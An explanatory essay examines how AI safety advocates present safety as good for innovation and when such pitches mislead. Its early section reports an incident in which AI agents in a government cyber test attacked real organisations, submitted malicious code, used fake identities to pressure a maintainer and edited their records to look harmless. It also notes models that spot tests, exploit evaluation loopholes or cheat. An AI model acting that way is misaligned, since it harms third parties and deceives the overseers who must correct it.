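# Presenting AI safety as good for innovation: why advocates do it and when it misrepresents the field

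## What does AI safety claim, and what does it mean to sell it as a means to innovation?

AI safety is research and policy aimed at preventing serious harm from AI systems, including loss of human control over them. The people who do it work in universities, the companies that build the most capable models, government institutes and non-profit groups. Some test models for dangerous abilities, some study how training shapes a model's behaviour, and others draft rules for developers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, describes the technical side of the field as "focused on making AI more trustworthy rather than merely more powerful".

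Much of AI safety's success depends on people with other priorities. Founders, investors, engineers and pro-growth officials often judge a proposal first by its effect on technical progress or growth. Advocates who address this innovation-minded audience tend to argue that safety work brings better products, wider adoption or national advantage. Whether that argument is fair depends on what the field claims.

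Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers or users intend, including when nobody is watching it. Reliability is how consistently a product does what its user expects in ordinary use. A model could score very well on reliability and still act differently when its inputs suggest that nobody is checking. It also matters whose intentions count, because a system that does what its user intends may still harm other people. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment with an advisory panel from more than 30 countries, note that alignment can refer to the intentions of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole.

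### What the field claims, and who disagrees

Most of what AI safety researchers tell outsiders comes down to four claims, each harder to accept than the last:

- Present systems sometimes behave in ways nobody intended.
- More capable systems may be harder to control.
- The worst outcomes could be catastrophic.
- Some safety measures may require slower development.

An incident from July 2026 illustrates unintended behaviour. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, set AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. It ran the exercise 122 times across seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents in 10 of those runs took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, directed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's model Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions,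 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. The Mythos 5 actions occurred in nine of that model's 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

In the worst sequence, one agent submitted malicious code to a public open-source project, then created fake identities and used them to pressure a maintainer to approve it. When someone publicly challenged the submission, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no real-world harm from the incident.

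The conditions were unusual. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters, and in some runs a faulty prompt implied that no permitted solution existed. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. But AISI also saw this conduct in some runs where the agent had the instructions it needed. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues then re-created the exercise in simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models.

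Hardly anyone denies that such things happen, but people disagree about what they show. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, blamed the testers, telling Scientific American in *AI agents went rogue again* that "you just don't test without monitoring". Results also vary widely with the test. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested four earlier models as coding assistants and confirmed no case of them sabotaging safety research. RealClearWorld's *Stop the AI Panic* (2026) accepts that AI systems behave unexpectedly in unusual cases but treats this as an engineering and governance problem to solve with rigorous testing, outside audits and clear standards.

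The claim about control is more about the future. *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot* (2026), published by the security think tank CNAS, states that "AI capabilities are advancing faster than our ability to reliably control them." One reason to believe this is that testing has become less informative. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed until after release.

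However, AISI found that every model in one set of cyber evaluations tried to cheat some of the time, and the more capable ones showed no clear tendency to cheat more. It attributed much of the variation to how developers had trained each model. This weakens the simple claim that misbehaviour rises steadily with ability, but not the better claim that, even at a constant rate of misbehaviour, a more capable system can do more damage each time and may be harder to catch.

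Experts seriously disagree about catastrophic risks. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. According to Bengio and colleagues, a severe loss of control requires AI systems to have the capabilities to undermine human control, a propensity to use them that way, and a deployment that gives them the opportunity. Some experts find an outcome as bad as extinction plausible, while others expect that systems will never acquire the capabilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. The AISI incident provides some evidence about propensity and opportunity, but much less about whether an AI system could defeat determined human resistance, since one careful maintainer was enough to stop the code.

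Critics of the extinction claim do not all make the same complaint:

- CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, from a Washington policy institute, rejects it outright and places it in a long line of predicted disasters that never came.
- ITIF's *There's Little Evidence for Today's AI Alarmism* (2023), from a pro-innovation think tank, objected to a public statement that set AI beside pandemics and nuclear war. Those horrors are real, it argued, while many AI risks remain vague.
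- Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* puts documented harms first, such as facial recognition that limits basic freedoms, and expects work on them to reduce the larger danger along the way.
- Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* would also give most effort to urgent risks, but thinks officials need to understand the existential one.

Someone in the last group might support quite a lot of safety work, including a testing law that someone in the first group might support for unrelated reasons.

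The claim about slower development applies only when a developer finds a dangerous fault that it cannot yet fix and must either wait or carry on regardless. In one such case, OpenAI took a misaligned internal model offline while it built new safeguards, as the blogger thezvi recounts in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*. A pause like this at one company is much smaller than a slowdown across the industry, and people who support one often oppose the other. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) draws on interviews with AI professionals in 2021 and 2023 and on a large body of newspaper articles and social media posts. It identifies whether to slow down or speed up AI development as one of the main disputes through which people make sense of the technology.

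### Framing and the instrumental pitch

Framing means stressing certain aspects of a subject so that an audience sees it in a particular way. Sociologists use "frame" for the mental scheme through which people interpret events, and Anthis and colleagues describe a "strategic frame" as one that a firm or industry deliberately adopts to advance its interests. A frame spreads when it has resonance, meaning it fits what a group already cares about or experiences.

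Their example from the recycling trade shows that a frame can serve an interest and still inform people. In the postwar decades, American recyclers struggled against the phrase "resource recovery", which covered both recycling and burning rubbish. They moved the discussion to "resource recovery and recycling", which was more accurate and helped them by making the advantages of recycling easier to see.

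An instrumental pitch presents AI safety as a means to something the audience already wants, such as innovation, profit or national advantage. An advocate might argue for testing a model because it might hurt people, which treats safety as an end, or because customers will trust it, which is an instrumental pitch. The same advocate may believe both arguments.

### Three claims inside one pitch

"Safety is good for innovation" is loose enough to cover three different claims:

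- Compatibility: a safety measure can go ahead without preventing innovation.
- Benefit: the measure produces more innovation, or better innovation, than there would be without it.
- Justification: the measure deserves support because of that benefit.

CSIS's *Managing Existential Risk from AI without Undercutting Innovation* claims in its title only that managing this risk is compatible with innovation. This is the easiest of the three claims to defend, partly because "compatible" can mean several things. For example, a test that delays a launch by two months is compatible with innovation, but not with the fastest possible launch.

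A safety measure can be compatible with innovation without helping it. For example, Casper and Mindermann list screening commercial orders for synthetic DNA as a measure against biological weapons. Such screening need not delay the development of a language model, but it will not improve the model either. Casper and Mindermann acknowledge that certain safety advances offer "minimal competitive edge while serving a common interest", and compare them to the safety information that rival aircraft makers share.

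Safety work can help innovation even if that is not why it deserves support. For example, defences against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, make agents easier to sell. Casper and Mindermann call concerns about reliability and security leading bottlenecks to adoption, and progress on them "as much an enabler of innovation as a safeguard". But if buyers stopped caring about hijacked agents while the agents went on harming third parties, someone who supported the defences for the sake of sales would drop them, while someone who supported them to prevent harm would push harder for them.

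The justification claim, that AI safety deserves support because it benefits innovation, has a weak and a strong reading. On the weak reading, the benefit is one reason among others, and anyone who values innovation can agree if the benefit is real. On the strong reading, it is the only reason, so support should end if the benefit does. Few AI safety researchers could accept the strong reading, because it would require them to abandon protections against catastrophe whenever those protections stopped helping innovation. An audience that hears only about the benefit may still adopt the strong reading.

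### One proposal, three listeners

Suppose an advocate wants a law that requires developers to have an outside body test their most powerful models before release, and to hold back any model that fails. She has two sentences to persuade each listener.

- To an engineer: "An outside team will try the model on hard tasks with network access and look for behaviour that your product tests were never built to find. You get the logs before your users find the fault, and if the fault is serious the release waits."
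- To an investor: "A model that attacks strangers' software can cost a company its customers and land it in court, and a test may catch the fault while it is still cheap to fix. Testing takes money and time, and some of the harm it prevents would have fallen on people who are neither customers nor shareholders."
- To a minister: "Hospitals and firms may adopt AI more readily once someone other than the seller has checked it, and the government would hear about dangerous abilities before the public met them. The law has to include a power to stop a release, and that power will sometimes delay a domestic company."

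She emphasizes debugging to one listener, liability to another and adoption to the third, but her proposal does not change. All three learn that testing comes before release and has a price. The investor also hears why private interest alone is not enough, which matches the finding of Bengio and colleagues that developers bear only part of the potential cost of the risks they create. If the three compared notes, they would find that they had all agreed to the same law.

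That is ordinary tailoring. An advocate may choose her vocabulary, her examples, the order of her points and which real benefits to mention. She doesn't have to give an engineer the budget figures or cover every theory of how AI might go wrong. A pitch misrepresents the field when it leaves the listener with a false belief that matters to the decision, which can happen in four ways.

The most obvious way to misrepresent AI safety is to say something false about it, such as telling an investor that testing never delays a launch, or telling a minister that a model is safe because it passed its tests. Passing is weaker evidence of safety if the model can recognise a test, because it may behave differently when tested.

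A pitch can also mislead by leaving out a claim that would change the listener's decision. If the minister hears about public trust but not about the power to stop a release, every sentence may be true, but the minister's consent means little. It is harder to judge whether leaving out existential risk misleads. A minister who shares the outlook of *Stop the AI Panic* would probably vote for testing either way, so the omission may not affect that vote. But it could matter a great deal a month later, when the same minister decides whether the testers should look for biased outputs or for attempts by the AI to escape human control.

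Substituting an easier problem is harder to spot, because the easier problem is usually worth solving too. The advocate describes alignment, then offers evidence about reliability. But an agent that always completes its assigned task, deceiving strangers when necessary, might look highly reliable to a buyer who sees only the finished work. AISI makes a related distinction between testing what a model can do and testing whether it will misbehave when it has the opportunity, and calls the latter "a significantly harder scientific problem". A listener who accepts evidence of reliability as evidence of alignment may conclude that ordinary quality control is enough.

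Finally, a pitch can imply a limit on what its author will ask for later. An advocate who says "One test before release, and then we leave you alone" is being misleading if she expects to seek licences or a slower pace of development next year, even if the present bill contains only a single test. Advocates are not obliged to forecast every demand they might make, and many do not know what measures the evidence will justify. Those who do not know can accurately tell the minister that testing may reveal problems that need stronger measures, and that they would then come back to ask for them.

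## Who has made this argument, to whom, and in what words?

For more than a decade, advocates have told audiences as different as computer scientists and Republican lawmakers that AI safety is good for innovation. They changed their wording for each audience, and often what they asked for too.

### Machine-learning researchers

People who worried about advanced AI first had to persuade the researchers building it. In 2014 Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the field's standard textbook, explained the difficulty to the charity evaluator GiveWell. According to GiveWell's notes, *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014*, AI experts had invested deeply in the technology's promise, and some took any talk of risk as an attack by technophobes. Russell thought they had misjudged the trade-off. In an argument that many later pitches rely on, he said that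 advanced AI could bring enormous benefits but that reckless deployment would lose all of them, because society tolerates a technology like nuclear power only if people think it is safe.

In January 2015 Russell drafted an open letter to the whole field, the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). The institute is a non-profit that works "to mitigate existential risks to humanity", as the campaign Stop Killer Robots reported at the time, but the letter does not mention extinction. It lists the possible benefits of AI, including the end of disease and poverty, and refers to dangers only as "potential pitfalls". The signatories asked for more research on making AI systems "robust and beneficial". Within days one of them, Elon Musk, announced $10 million for this research. About 300 research groups had applied by the end of March,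 according to Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015).

People who agreed on little else signed the *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) from CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk. The first 70 or so signatories include all three founders of DeepMind and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had warned about superintelligent AI for years. Yann LeCun, then head of Facebook's AI laboratory and later a prominent sceptic of existential risk, also signed. So did the Oxford researcher Anders Sandberg, who wrote in *Artificial intelligence* (2015) that the letter "makes sense even if one doesn't worry about superintelligence or existential risk", though he also said that the most serious risks would come from very capable future systems. In September 2025 the institute asked for much more, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is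 broad scientific consensus that it can be safe and strong public support for it.

Russell made the commercial case in his interview with Quanta Magazine, saying that a household robot needs a good grasp of human values and that there is "a huge economic incentive to get it right". He said people would stop buying robots if one found the fridge empty and cooked the cat for the children's dinner. But he also asked whether values good enough for a simple machine would keep a far more intelligent one in check, and said he did not know. The incentive to fix faults that customers notice may not extend to the faults that worried him most.

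Russell also objected to treating safety as a separate subject. He has compared AI with civil engineering, where nobody needs a special term for building bridges that stay up. In his slides for *AI: The Story So Far*, he answered the charge of being a Luddite by arguing that a nuclear fusion researcher who points out that a reactor needs containment is not against fusion. In another talk, *AI: What If We Succeed?*, he said that AI as a whole, not just AI safety, would have to become much more like aviation and nuclear power.

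Engineers may find these comparisons flattering, since they make safety part of doing the job well. But they also set a high standard, because nobody opens a bridge or flies a new airliner before extensive checks. Andrew Barto, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training a system through rewards), signed the 2023 open letter that asked AI companies to pause their largest training runs for six months. In an interview for *Why They're Worried* (2023), a study of the signatories' motives, he said that civil engineers with a new design "won't just build a bridge and let the public try it". Advocates can therefore use the bridge comparison to ask for delay as well as to promise that safety and progress go together.

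In 2016 many researchers still refused to discuss long-term risk. Ariel Conn (2016), in a podcast *Transcript* from the Future of Life Institute, described watching four White House symposia on AI that summer, at which speaker after speaker insisted on short-term issues only. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, gave such people something to work on without first settling that dispute. Their paper is about accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that comes from poor design, and sets out five research problems:

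- Avoiding side effects: a system should not damage things that its instructions failed to mention.
- Avoiding reward hacking: it should not earn a high score through a trick that defeats the purpose of the task.
- Scalable supervision: it should behave well even when people can check its work only occasionally.
- Safe exploration: it should not try disastrous actions while it is learning.
- Distributional shift: it should cope when conditions differ from those in its training.

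*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had authors from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, and two of them, Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, later co-founded Anthropic. A third, Jacob Steinhardt, had sat in on the conversation with GiveWell in which Russell called the lack of a technical framework the key obstacle to research on AI risk. Olah (2016) announced the paper on Google's research blog in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*. He opened with the belief that AI would probably be "overwhelmingly useful and beneficial for humanity", and described most earlier discussion of the risks as hypothetical and speculative. In the paper, the group wrote that one "need not invoke these extreme scenarios" to discuss accidents. They appealed to researchers' taste for well-defined problems and did not promise faster progress or better sales.

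### Officials in Europe and China

European officials heard a more commercial version of the argument. In April 2019, the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI, whose 52 members came from universities, companies and civil society, published ethics guidelines. The group defined trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust, and presented it as a competitive advantage for Europe because people and firms would prefer systems they could trust. It asked developers to meet seven requirements, including human oversight, technical robustness and transparency, but these were voluntary, and binding EU law came later. Trustworthy AI also covers privacy and discrimination, so an official could accept the whole case without having a view on whether people might lose control of AI.

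China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, commit the state to equal emphasis on development and security. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and the measures cover political content as well as technical faults. Chinese regulators have less need to persuade anyone than outside advocates do. They are announcing that the country will pursue both goals, and they keep the power to decide what happens when the two conflict.

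### The general policy reader

Yoshua Bengio and Daniel Privitera wrote an essay for Time shortly before world leaders met at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023 for the first international summit on AI safety. Bengio is a Turing Award-winning computer scientist who went on to chair the International AI Safety Report, and Privitera runs a centre that studies AI risks. "We do not have to choose," they wrote, complaining that debates about regulation keep presenting false choices between progress, safety and democratic participation.

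Their proposals start with things that a pro-growth reader would like. Governments would fund useful applications of existing models, and a three-person start-up would not have to answer for faults in the large model it builds on. The rest of the list is much stricter:

- binding global rules on AI research and development
- mandatory outside testing of new models
- worldwide tracking of who is using the chips needed to build them
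- possibly a licensing system that lets only certified companies train the next generation of general-purpose models.

Bengio and Privitera added that the world might at some point have to slow down or pause certain kinds of AI development, and that tracking chips would make this easier.

Whether all this is compatible with progress depends on what progress means. The two authors mean cures, productivity and help with climate change, and they hope to get much of that from existing models. A company denied a licence for its next model would be unlikely to agree that nobody had to choose between safety and progress. Still, readers who finished the essay would know that a pause was possible.

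### Believers in technological progress

In 2023, when fear of AI had just reached the major newspapers, Jason Crawford published *A plea for solutionism on AI safety* on The Roots of Progress, a project he founded that studies and promotes technological progress. He wrote for people who were tempted to dismiss the whole subject, and urged them to identify the risks and solve them rather than dismiss them or despair.

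Crawford's main argument is historical. The first cars had no seat belts, and many early X-ray technicians lost their hands to radiation damage. Engineers and doctors learned to prevent such injuries, and he counts these advances as progress in the same sense as a faster car or a new drug. Unlike most instrumental pitches, this argument doesn't require proof that a given safety measure also raises output, because it treats safety as part of progress.

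Crawford shared many of his readers' grievances. He thought excessive concern for safety had stunted nuclear power and delayed lifesaving treatments, and that people who sincerely fear a technology often find themselves allied with firms that want to keep competitors out. His second argument, which he called secondary, was political. Because the public was already worried, governments would adopt someone else's solution if supporters of technology offered none. He feared an agency that demanded proof of safety before approving any AI system and ended up approving nothing. He preferred the American approach to self-driving cars, in which companies continued developing the cars while deploying them cautiously and in stages.

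Crawford asked technologists to eagerly look for risks, but "not in order to slow or stop progress". Of these pitches, his fits least well with the view of many AI safety researchers that some measures may require slower development.

Helen Toner addressed the same readers from the other side of the debate. She sat on the OpenAI board that dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, and has had to deny that the dismissal was a plot by safety advocates. *We're Arguing About AI Safety Wrong* (Toner, 2025) borrows a distinction that Virginia Postrel drew in a 1998 book between "dynamism", a world of constant creation and competition, and "stasis", a regulated world that values stability and control.

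Toner thought it wrong to call AI safety advocates anti-technology, since most of those she knows are enthusiasts and early adopters. But she agreed with the critics that some of their proposals favour stasis. Her examples include:

- a paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which suggests that civilisation might need worldwide real-time surveillance to survive certain inventions
- the common assumption that it would be safer to have fewer leading AI projects, ideally one
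- efforts to stop misuse by restricting who has access to dangerous technology
- the campaign in 2023 for licences to train the most powerful models.

In August 2023, Toner had co-organised two workshops that concluded licensing was not feasible at the time. Soon afterwards, Bengio and Privitera suggested licensing in Time magazine as one of the policies that would let the world have both progress and safety.

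Toner then argued that AI also threatens dynamism. If AI systems took over, or a few people used AI to seize power, most humans would have no room to experiment or compete. She therefore looked for policies that reduce those dangers without concentrating control, and named transparency, protection for whistleblowers, independent audits and technology that defends against other technology. She also supported open models, with some extra caution before anyone releases the most advanced ones. She admitted that she had no complete solution. Her essay stands out because she let her audience's values change which policies she proposed, while most advocates change only how they describe their policies.

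### Conservatives in Washington

In February 2025 US Vice President JD Vance used a speech at the Paris AI summit to shift the conversation from AI safety to AI opportunity. Later that month Judd Rosenblatt published an essay for conservatives. He runs AE Studio, a technology firm that does alignment research. In *Alignment can be the "Military-Grade Engineering" of AI*, Rosenblatt (2025) observed that some policymakers and investors associate the word "safety" with paperwork, delay and lost markets. Experts themselves speak of an alignment tax, meaning the capability, money or time a developer gives up to make a system aligned.

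Rosenblatt replied that alignment is not a burden on balance, because many alignment methods also make a model more capable, an effect known as a negative alignment tax. He cited ten technical papers, but his main example was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Researchers developed it to make models less harmful, and the leading companies now use it because it makes their products better.

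Rosenblatt compared alignment to the F-16 fighter jet. Its designers wanted a light, agile aircraft, and military leaders thought them naive until the plane beat heavier ones. Other countries then bought it for its performance, whatever they thought of the theory behind it. AE Studio also published a version for people who already work on alignment. It uses clean energy as the example instead of the fighter, citing the fall in the cost of solar power from $100 per watt in the 1970s to less than 30 cents. Only this version includes a caveat about superintelligent systems. In the military version, Rosenblatt includes himself among "us conservatives".

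He made three main requests of government:

- Reward companies that adopt the best alignment methods, with grants, computing credits or preference in contracts, and do not penalise the others.
- Put AI agents to work on alignment research on a large scale.
- Require computing centres on federal land to set aside part of their capacity for "capability-friendly alignment R&D".

None of these would stop a company from releasing a dangerous model. The phrase "capability-friendly" also excludes any alignment research that would make a model safer but reduce its performance. Rosenblatt also wanted public money for neglected approaches to alignment, which are AE Studio's speciality.

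AE Studio still makes this case on its website, where it now calls alignment "a national asset", arguing that the armed forces and critical infrastructure need models that behave predictably. It adds that three government marketplaces for defence and intelligence technology have assessed its work as eligible for contracts.

On its website, the company also gives a less familiar reason to link alignment with capability. It argues that future models may keep learning after release, which could remove any alignment that holds them back. Alignment that improves performance would last, because each round of improvement would favour it. This reverses the usual instrumental pitch by making better performance a means to lasting safety. The company also now states that RLHF shapes a model's behaviour without aligning "the model underneath". That weakens the 2025 essay's main example, although Rosenblatt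 had admitted in a note that RLHF had serious shortcomings.

### Investors

In *How profits can drive AI safety* (2025), written for the publication Transformer, Geoff Ralston complained that "safety" had become a dirty word in parts of Silicon Valley and proposed to "make safety profitable". Ralston, a former president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, has a direct financial interest in this argument because he founded the Safe AI Fund, which invests in companies that sell safety and security tools.

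Ralston cited aviation and cybersecurity as precedents. People board airliners without hesitation because decades of careful work made flying safe, and a cybersecurity industry worth $300 billion a year supports online business rather than holding it back. His fund has backed a company that uses cryptography to confirm where an AI model is running, and another that develops insurance standards for AI agents. He said openly that investors in such firms are "chasing returns" and that wider adoption of AI is a side effect.

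Ralston also acknowledged that markets alone are unlikely to deal with existential threats from misaligned systems or with permanent authoritarian rule through surveillance. He said those threats need public investment, international cooperation and long-term research. An investor who reads the whole essay therefore learns that Ralston's fund addresses only part of the problem and leaves out the worst risks.

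### Developing countries

The Global Majority means the countries, mostly in Africa, Asia and Latin America, where most of the world's people live. Their governments are under pressure to adopt AI quickly so as not to fall further behind, and may regard safety as a concern for rich countries. Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan (2025), in *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries*, told them that safety and security are "the conditions for sustainable innovation". All three work for organisations concerned with AI safety, security or governance. Wiaterek and Perlo (2025), in *AI Safety and Security Enable Innovation in Global Majority Countries (Extended Abstract)*, called the choice between safety and innovation a "false dichotomy".

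Their best example is M-PESA, a Kenyan service for sending money by mobile phone. They argue that users trusted it because it had strong security and institutional backing, and that its wide adoption transformed the economy. Their other cases are about avoiding losses. The Philippines spent more than $2 billion on the Bataan nuclear plant, which never operated, and a ransomware attack in 2022 cost Costa Rica about 2.4% of its annual GDP. Those cases show that neglecting risk can be ruinous, but not that safety work produces innovation. One of their figures is also wrong. They put the cost of cybercrime to African nations in 2021 at 10% of GDP, or $4.12 billion, but the continent's GDP is trillions of dollars.

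Wiaterek and colleagues asked these governments to build their own expertise in AI safety and to take part in international negotiations. They also wanted the February 2026 AI summit in India to centre on developing countries' priorities for innovation and on a safety-first approach. They define AI safety broadly, including bias and labour-market disruption, so a minister could agree with them while thinking mainly about jobs.

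### Which of the three claims each text makes

All these texts treat safety as compatible with innovation, at least for the measures they recommend. Some also claim that safety helps innovation, or that it deserves support for that reason. None presents innovation as the only reason to support safety. Even Rosenblatt, who relies most on the innovation argument, also describes alignment as a long-term hedge against existential threats.

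| Text | Furthest claim | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Open letter, Future of Life Institute | Compatible | Research can secure the benefits of AI and avoid its pitfalls |
| Russell, in Quanta Magazine | Helpful | People will not buy machines they distrust |
| Amodei and colleagues | Compatible | Accidents are a practical research problem |
| EU expert group | Worth supporting partly because helpful | Trust gives Europe a competitive advantage |
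| China's interim measures | Compatible | The state gives equal emphasis to development and security |
| Bengio and Privitera, in Time | Compatible | The right policies serve progress, safety and participation |
| Crawford, in The Roots of Progress | Worth supporting partly because helpful | Safety is itself a part of progress |
| Toner | Helpful, for some measures only | Preventing an AI takeover keeps the future open to experiment |
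| Rosenblatt | Worth supporting largely because helpful | Aligned models perform better |
| Ralston | Worth supporting partly because helpful | Safety products earn returns and build trust, but markets will not solve the gravest risks |
| Wiaterek and colleagues | Worth supporting largely because helpful | Lasting development depends on safety and security |

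## What are the strategic arguments for and against speaking this way?

People who agree on how dangerous AI is can still disagree about whether to begin by arguing that safety is good for innovation. They disagree partly about whether this is honest and partly about whether it works, and the disagreement often depends on how much the speaker wants from the audience.

### Why start from what the audience wants

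A rule works better when the people it binds don't resent it. *On the promotion of safe and socially beneficial artificial intelligence* (Baum, 2017) applies this idea to AI developers. Extrinsic measures, such as laws and company policies, push developers towards safe designs whether or not they care about safety, while intrinsic measures make them want safe designs. The paper's examples of intrinsic measures include social norms, messages from people developers respect, and messages framed to make safe designs appealing.

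Baum argued that even the success of a law depends partly on the motives of the people it governs. Most dog owners obey laws about cleaning up after their dogs, although the authorities rarely enforce them. But some people believe that a constitutional ban on burning the American flag would lead people to burn more flags in protest against censorship. AI developers who saw a safety law as an attack on their work might obey its wording but look for ways around its purpose, so advocates have reason to win them over first.

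The flag example is a guess, since the United States has never adopted such an amendment. Baum borrowed cases from other fields because there was little research on how to influence AI developers. His intrinsic measures also include stigma against harmful designs, which does not flatter developers. His work therefore gives advocates a reason to study what motivates developers, but doesn't show that praising innovation works best. A developer who tests her models only to increase sales does not want safety in Baum's sense, because her motive is sales.

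For the argument from alignment windfalls, that is enough. An alignment windfall, a close relative of Rosenblatt's negative alignment tax, is alignment work that also raises a company's profits, usually within a year. The argument has four steps:

1. Companies, and start-ups above all, search hard for anything profitable.
2. They can choose only among the methods they know about.
3. They know of few safety methods that pay, because start-ups rarely look more than a few months ahead and a company that finds such a method has reason to keep it secret.
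4. An advocate who finds and publicises these methods can therefore change what companies do without changing their values or the law.

Some product features serve both customers and safety. Elicit, an AI research assistant, breaks research tasks into small steps that users can inspect. This helps users check their answers, which need to be accurate because their reputations depend on them, and it also makes the system easier to supervise. Advocates can help create more cases where safety is good for business. Volvo could build a brand on airbags and crumple zones because car buyers cared about crashes, and a law that makes unsafe products expensive gives companies a similar reason to make safer ones.

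The argument that safety is good for innovation applies only to safety work that is profitable. Checking whether a model hides behaviour that appears in rare conditions does little for its everyday performance, and an AI system that avoids gathering resources and influence may earn less than one that pursues them. Companies would have no commercial reason to do either, even if they knew every available method, so giving them better information would not help.

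An advocate can also lose listeners who decide she is against technology or who dislike thinking about danger. *What Anthropic's Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry's painful lesson* (Gioino, 2026), an article in Fortune, describes how airlines dealt with this dislike. By the 1930s they kept mountains, night flights, open water and maintenance work out of their advertisements, because each might make a customer think of a crash. Pan Am advertised its security in the 1980s, during a wave of threats against transatlantic flights. In 1988 a bomb destroyed one of its aircraft over Lockerbie and killed 270 people. An aviation security expert told Fortune that the disaster persuaded the whole industry to give up the word "safe". Gioino thinks Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes all AI seem unsafe whenever he links his company with safety.

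Airlines could stop mentioning safety in their advertisements because the law still required safety briefings on board. An advocate who wants comparable rules for AI has to explain to someone why they are needed. Gioino also found that engineers, corporate buyers and investors responded favorably to Amodei's warnings and took them as a sign of diligence, though they may already have been inclined to trust Anthropic. The innovation pitch is meant to avoid alarming much the same people.

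Finally, many advocates mean what they say about progress. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley non-profit, wants governments to shut down the development of the most advanced AI worldwide. Yet in its 2024 communications strategy, MIRI said it would be "tragic" if humanity never built smarter-than-human systems, and that people should build them once they know how to do so safely. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, recalled that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. However, an advocate can sincerely value innovation and still want a particular safety measure for some other reason, and the audience may want to know her main reason.

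### The case for plain warning

Advisers have told MIRI to be more diplomatic and to stay well within the Overton window, the range of ideas people consider acceptable to discuss. MIRI refused for three reasons. Many other organisations already take the pragmatic approach, so it can fill a gap by being candid. Audiences are numb to ordinary politics and notice when someone is manipulating them. And only the full message could motivate the drastic measures it wants.

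The point about a gap supports a division of labour in which MIRI warns and others bargain. The other two imply that the bargainers are wasting their time, but only if they want what MIRI wants. An advocate who wants outside testing before release may not need to persuade anyone that AI could cause extinction, but one who wants a worldwide halt almost certainly does, because hardly anyone would believe that halting frontier AI helps innovation.

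Support won this way depends on another goal. A minister who backs testing because it will speed up adoption has little reason to defend the clause that lets testers stop a release. MIRI expects most safety legislation to have this problem. Policymakers build coalitions through compromise, and MIRI fears that they will weaken any bill meant to prevent human extinction until the bill no longer works.

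The best reply is that even temporary support can have lasting effects. A law stays in force until it is repealed, and a government testing team set up to encourage AI adoption may still find dangerous behaviour, which can give ministers new reasons to care about safety. The reply is weaker for repeated decisions such as product launches, because a company that delays one launch for commercial reasons will judge the next on the same grounds.

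Nate Soares, MIRI's president, thinks listeners sense when advocates are holding something back. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), he described an argument with a friend who had helped draft SB 1047, a California AI safety bill. Soares had wanted the bill to be explicit about the threat of extinction and to have real powers. The legislature passed a weakened version, which the governor vetoed in 2024. The friend concluded that a slightly milder bill might have become law.

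Soares concluded the opposite. He quoted Senator Ted Cruz saying that regulation would put the United States behind China, and JD Vance saying that it would entrench existing technology companies. Soares took this to mean that politicians saw the proposals as ordinary regulation of an ordinary industry. He thought this was partly understandable, because people who really expected everyone to die would probably ask for more than annual reports.

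That undersells the bill, which also required developers to be able to shut down their models. Neither of the remarks he quoted names the bill. Soares admitted that he and his friend had each taken the same events as support for what they already believed, so the events could not show which of them was right.

Soares had newer evidence from the book he wrote with Yudkowsky, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They asked seven national security professionals for endorsements. Five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement and one didn't have time. Soares also recalled a dinner with an elected official where he urged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest of them suggested that future AI might help Iran with nuclear material. The official replied by describing a far greater worry, that superintelligence would wipe out humanity, perhaps starting within three years.

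These stories suggest that advocates sometimes underestimate their listeners. But MIRI's president also reported that most people who work in AI and most elected officials declined to comment on the book, and that no member of Congress who praised it privately would do so in public. He succeeded mainly with people outside the innovation-minded audience. The friend from SB 1047 was impressed by the endorsements but pointed out that what worked in 2025 might have failed in 2023.

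A harsher charge is that being tactical about what one says can be dishonest. *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* (2023), by Connor Leahy, a co-founder of the AI safety company Conjecture, and his co-author Gabe, describes a line of reasoning they kept hearing from people in AI safety. These people thought it would be great to stop progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking, but they considered this infeasible and so argued for something feasible instead. Because sounding extreme would make the feasible thing harder to win, they thought they should be tactical about what they said, without actually lying. Leahy and Gabe reply that hiding beliefs in a way that predictably gives people false ones is lying, whatever the intention.

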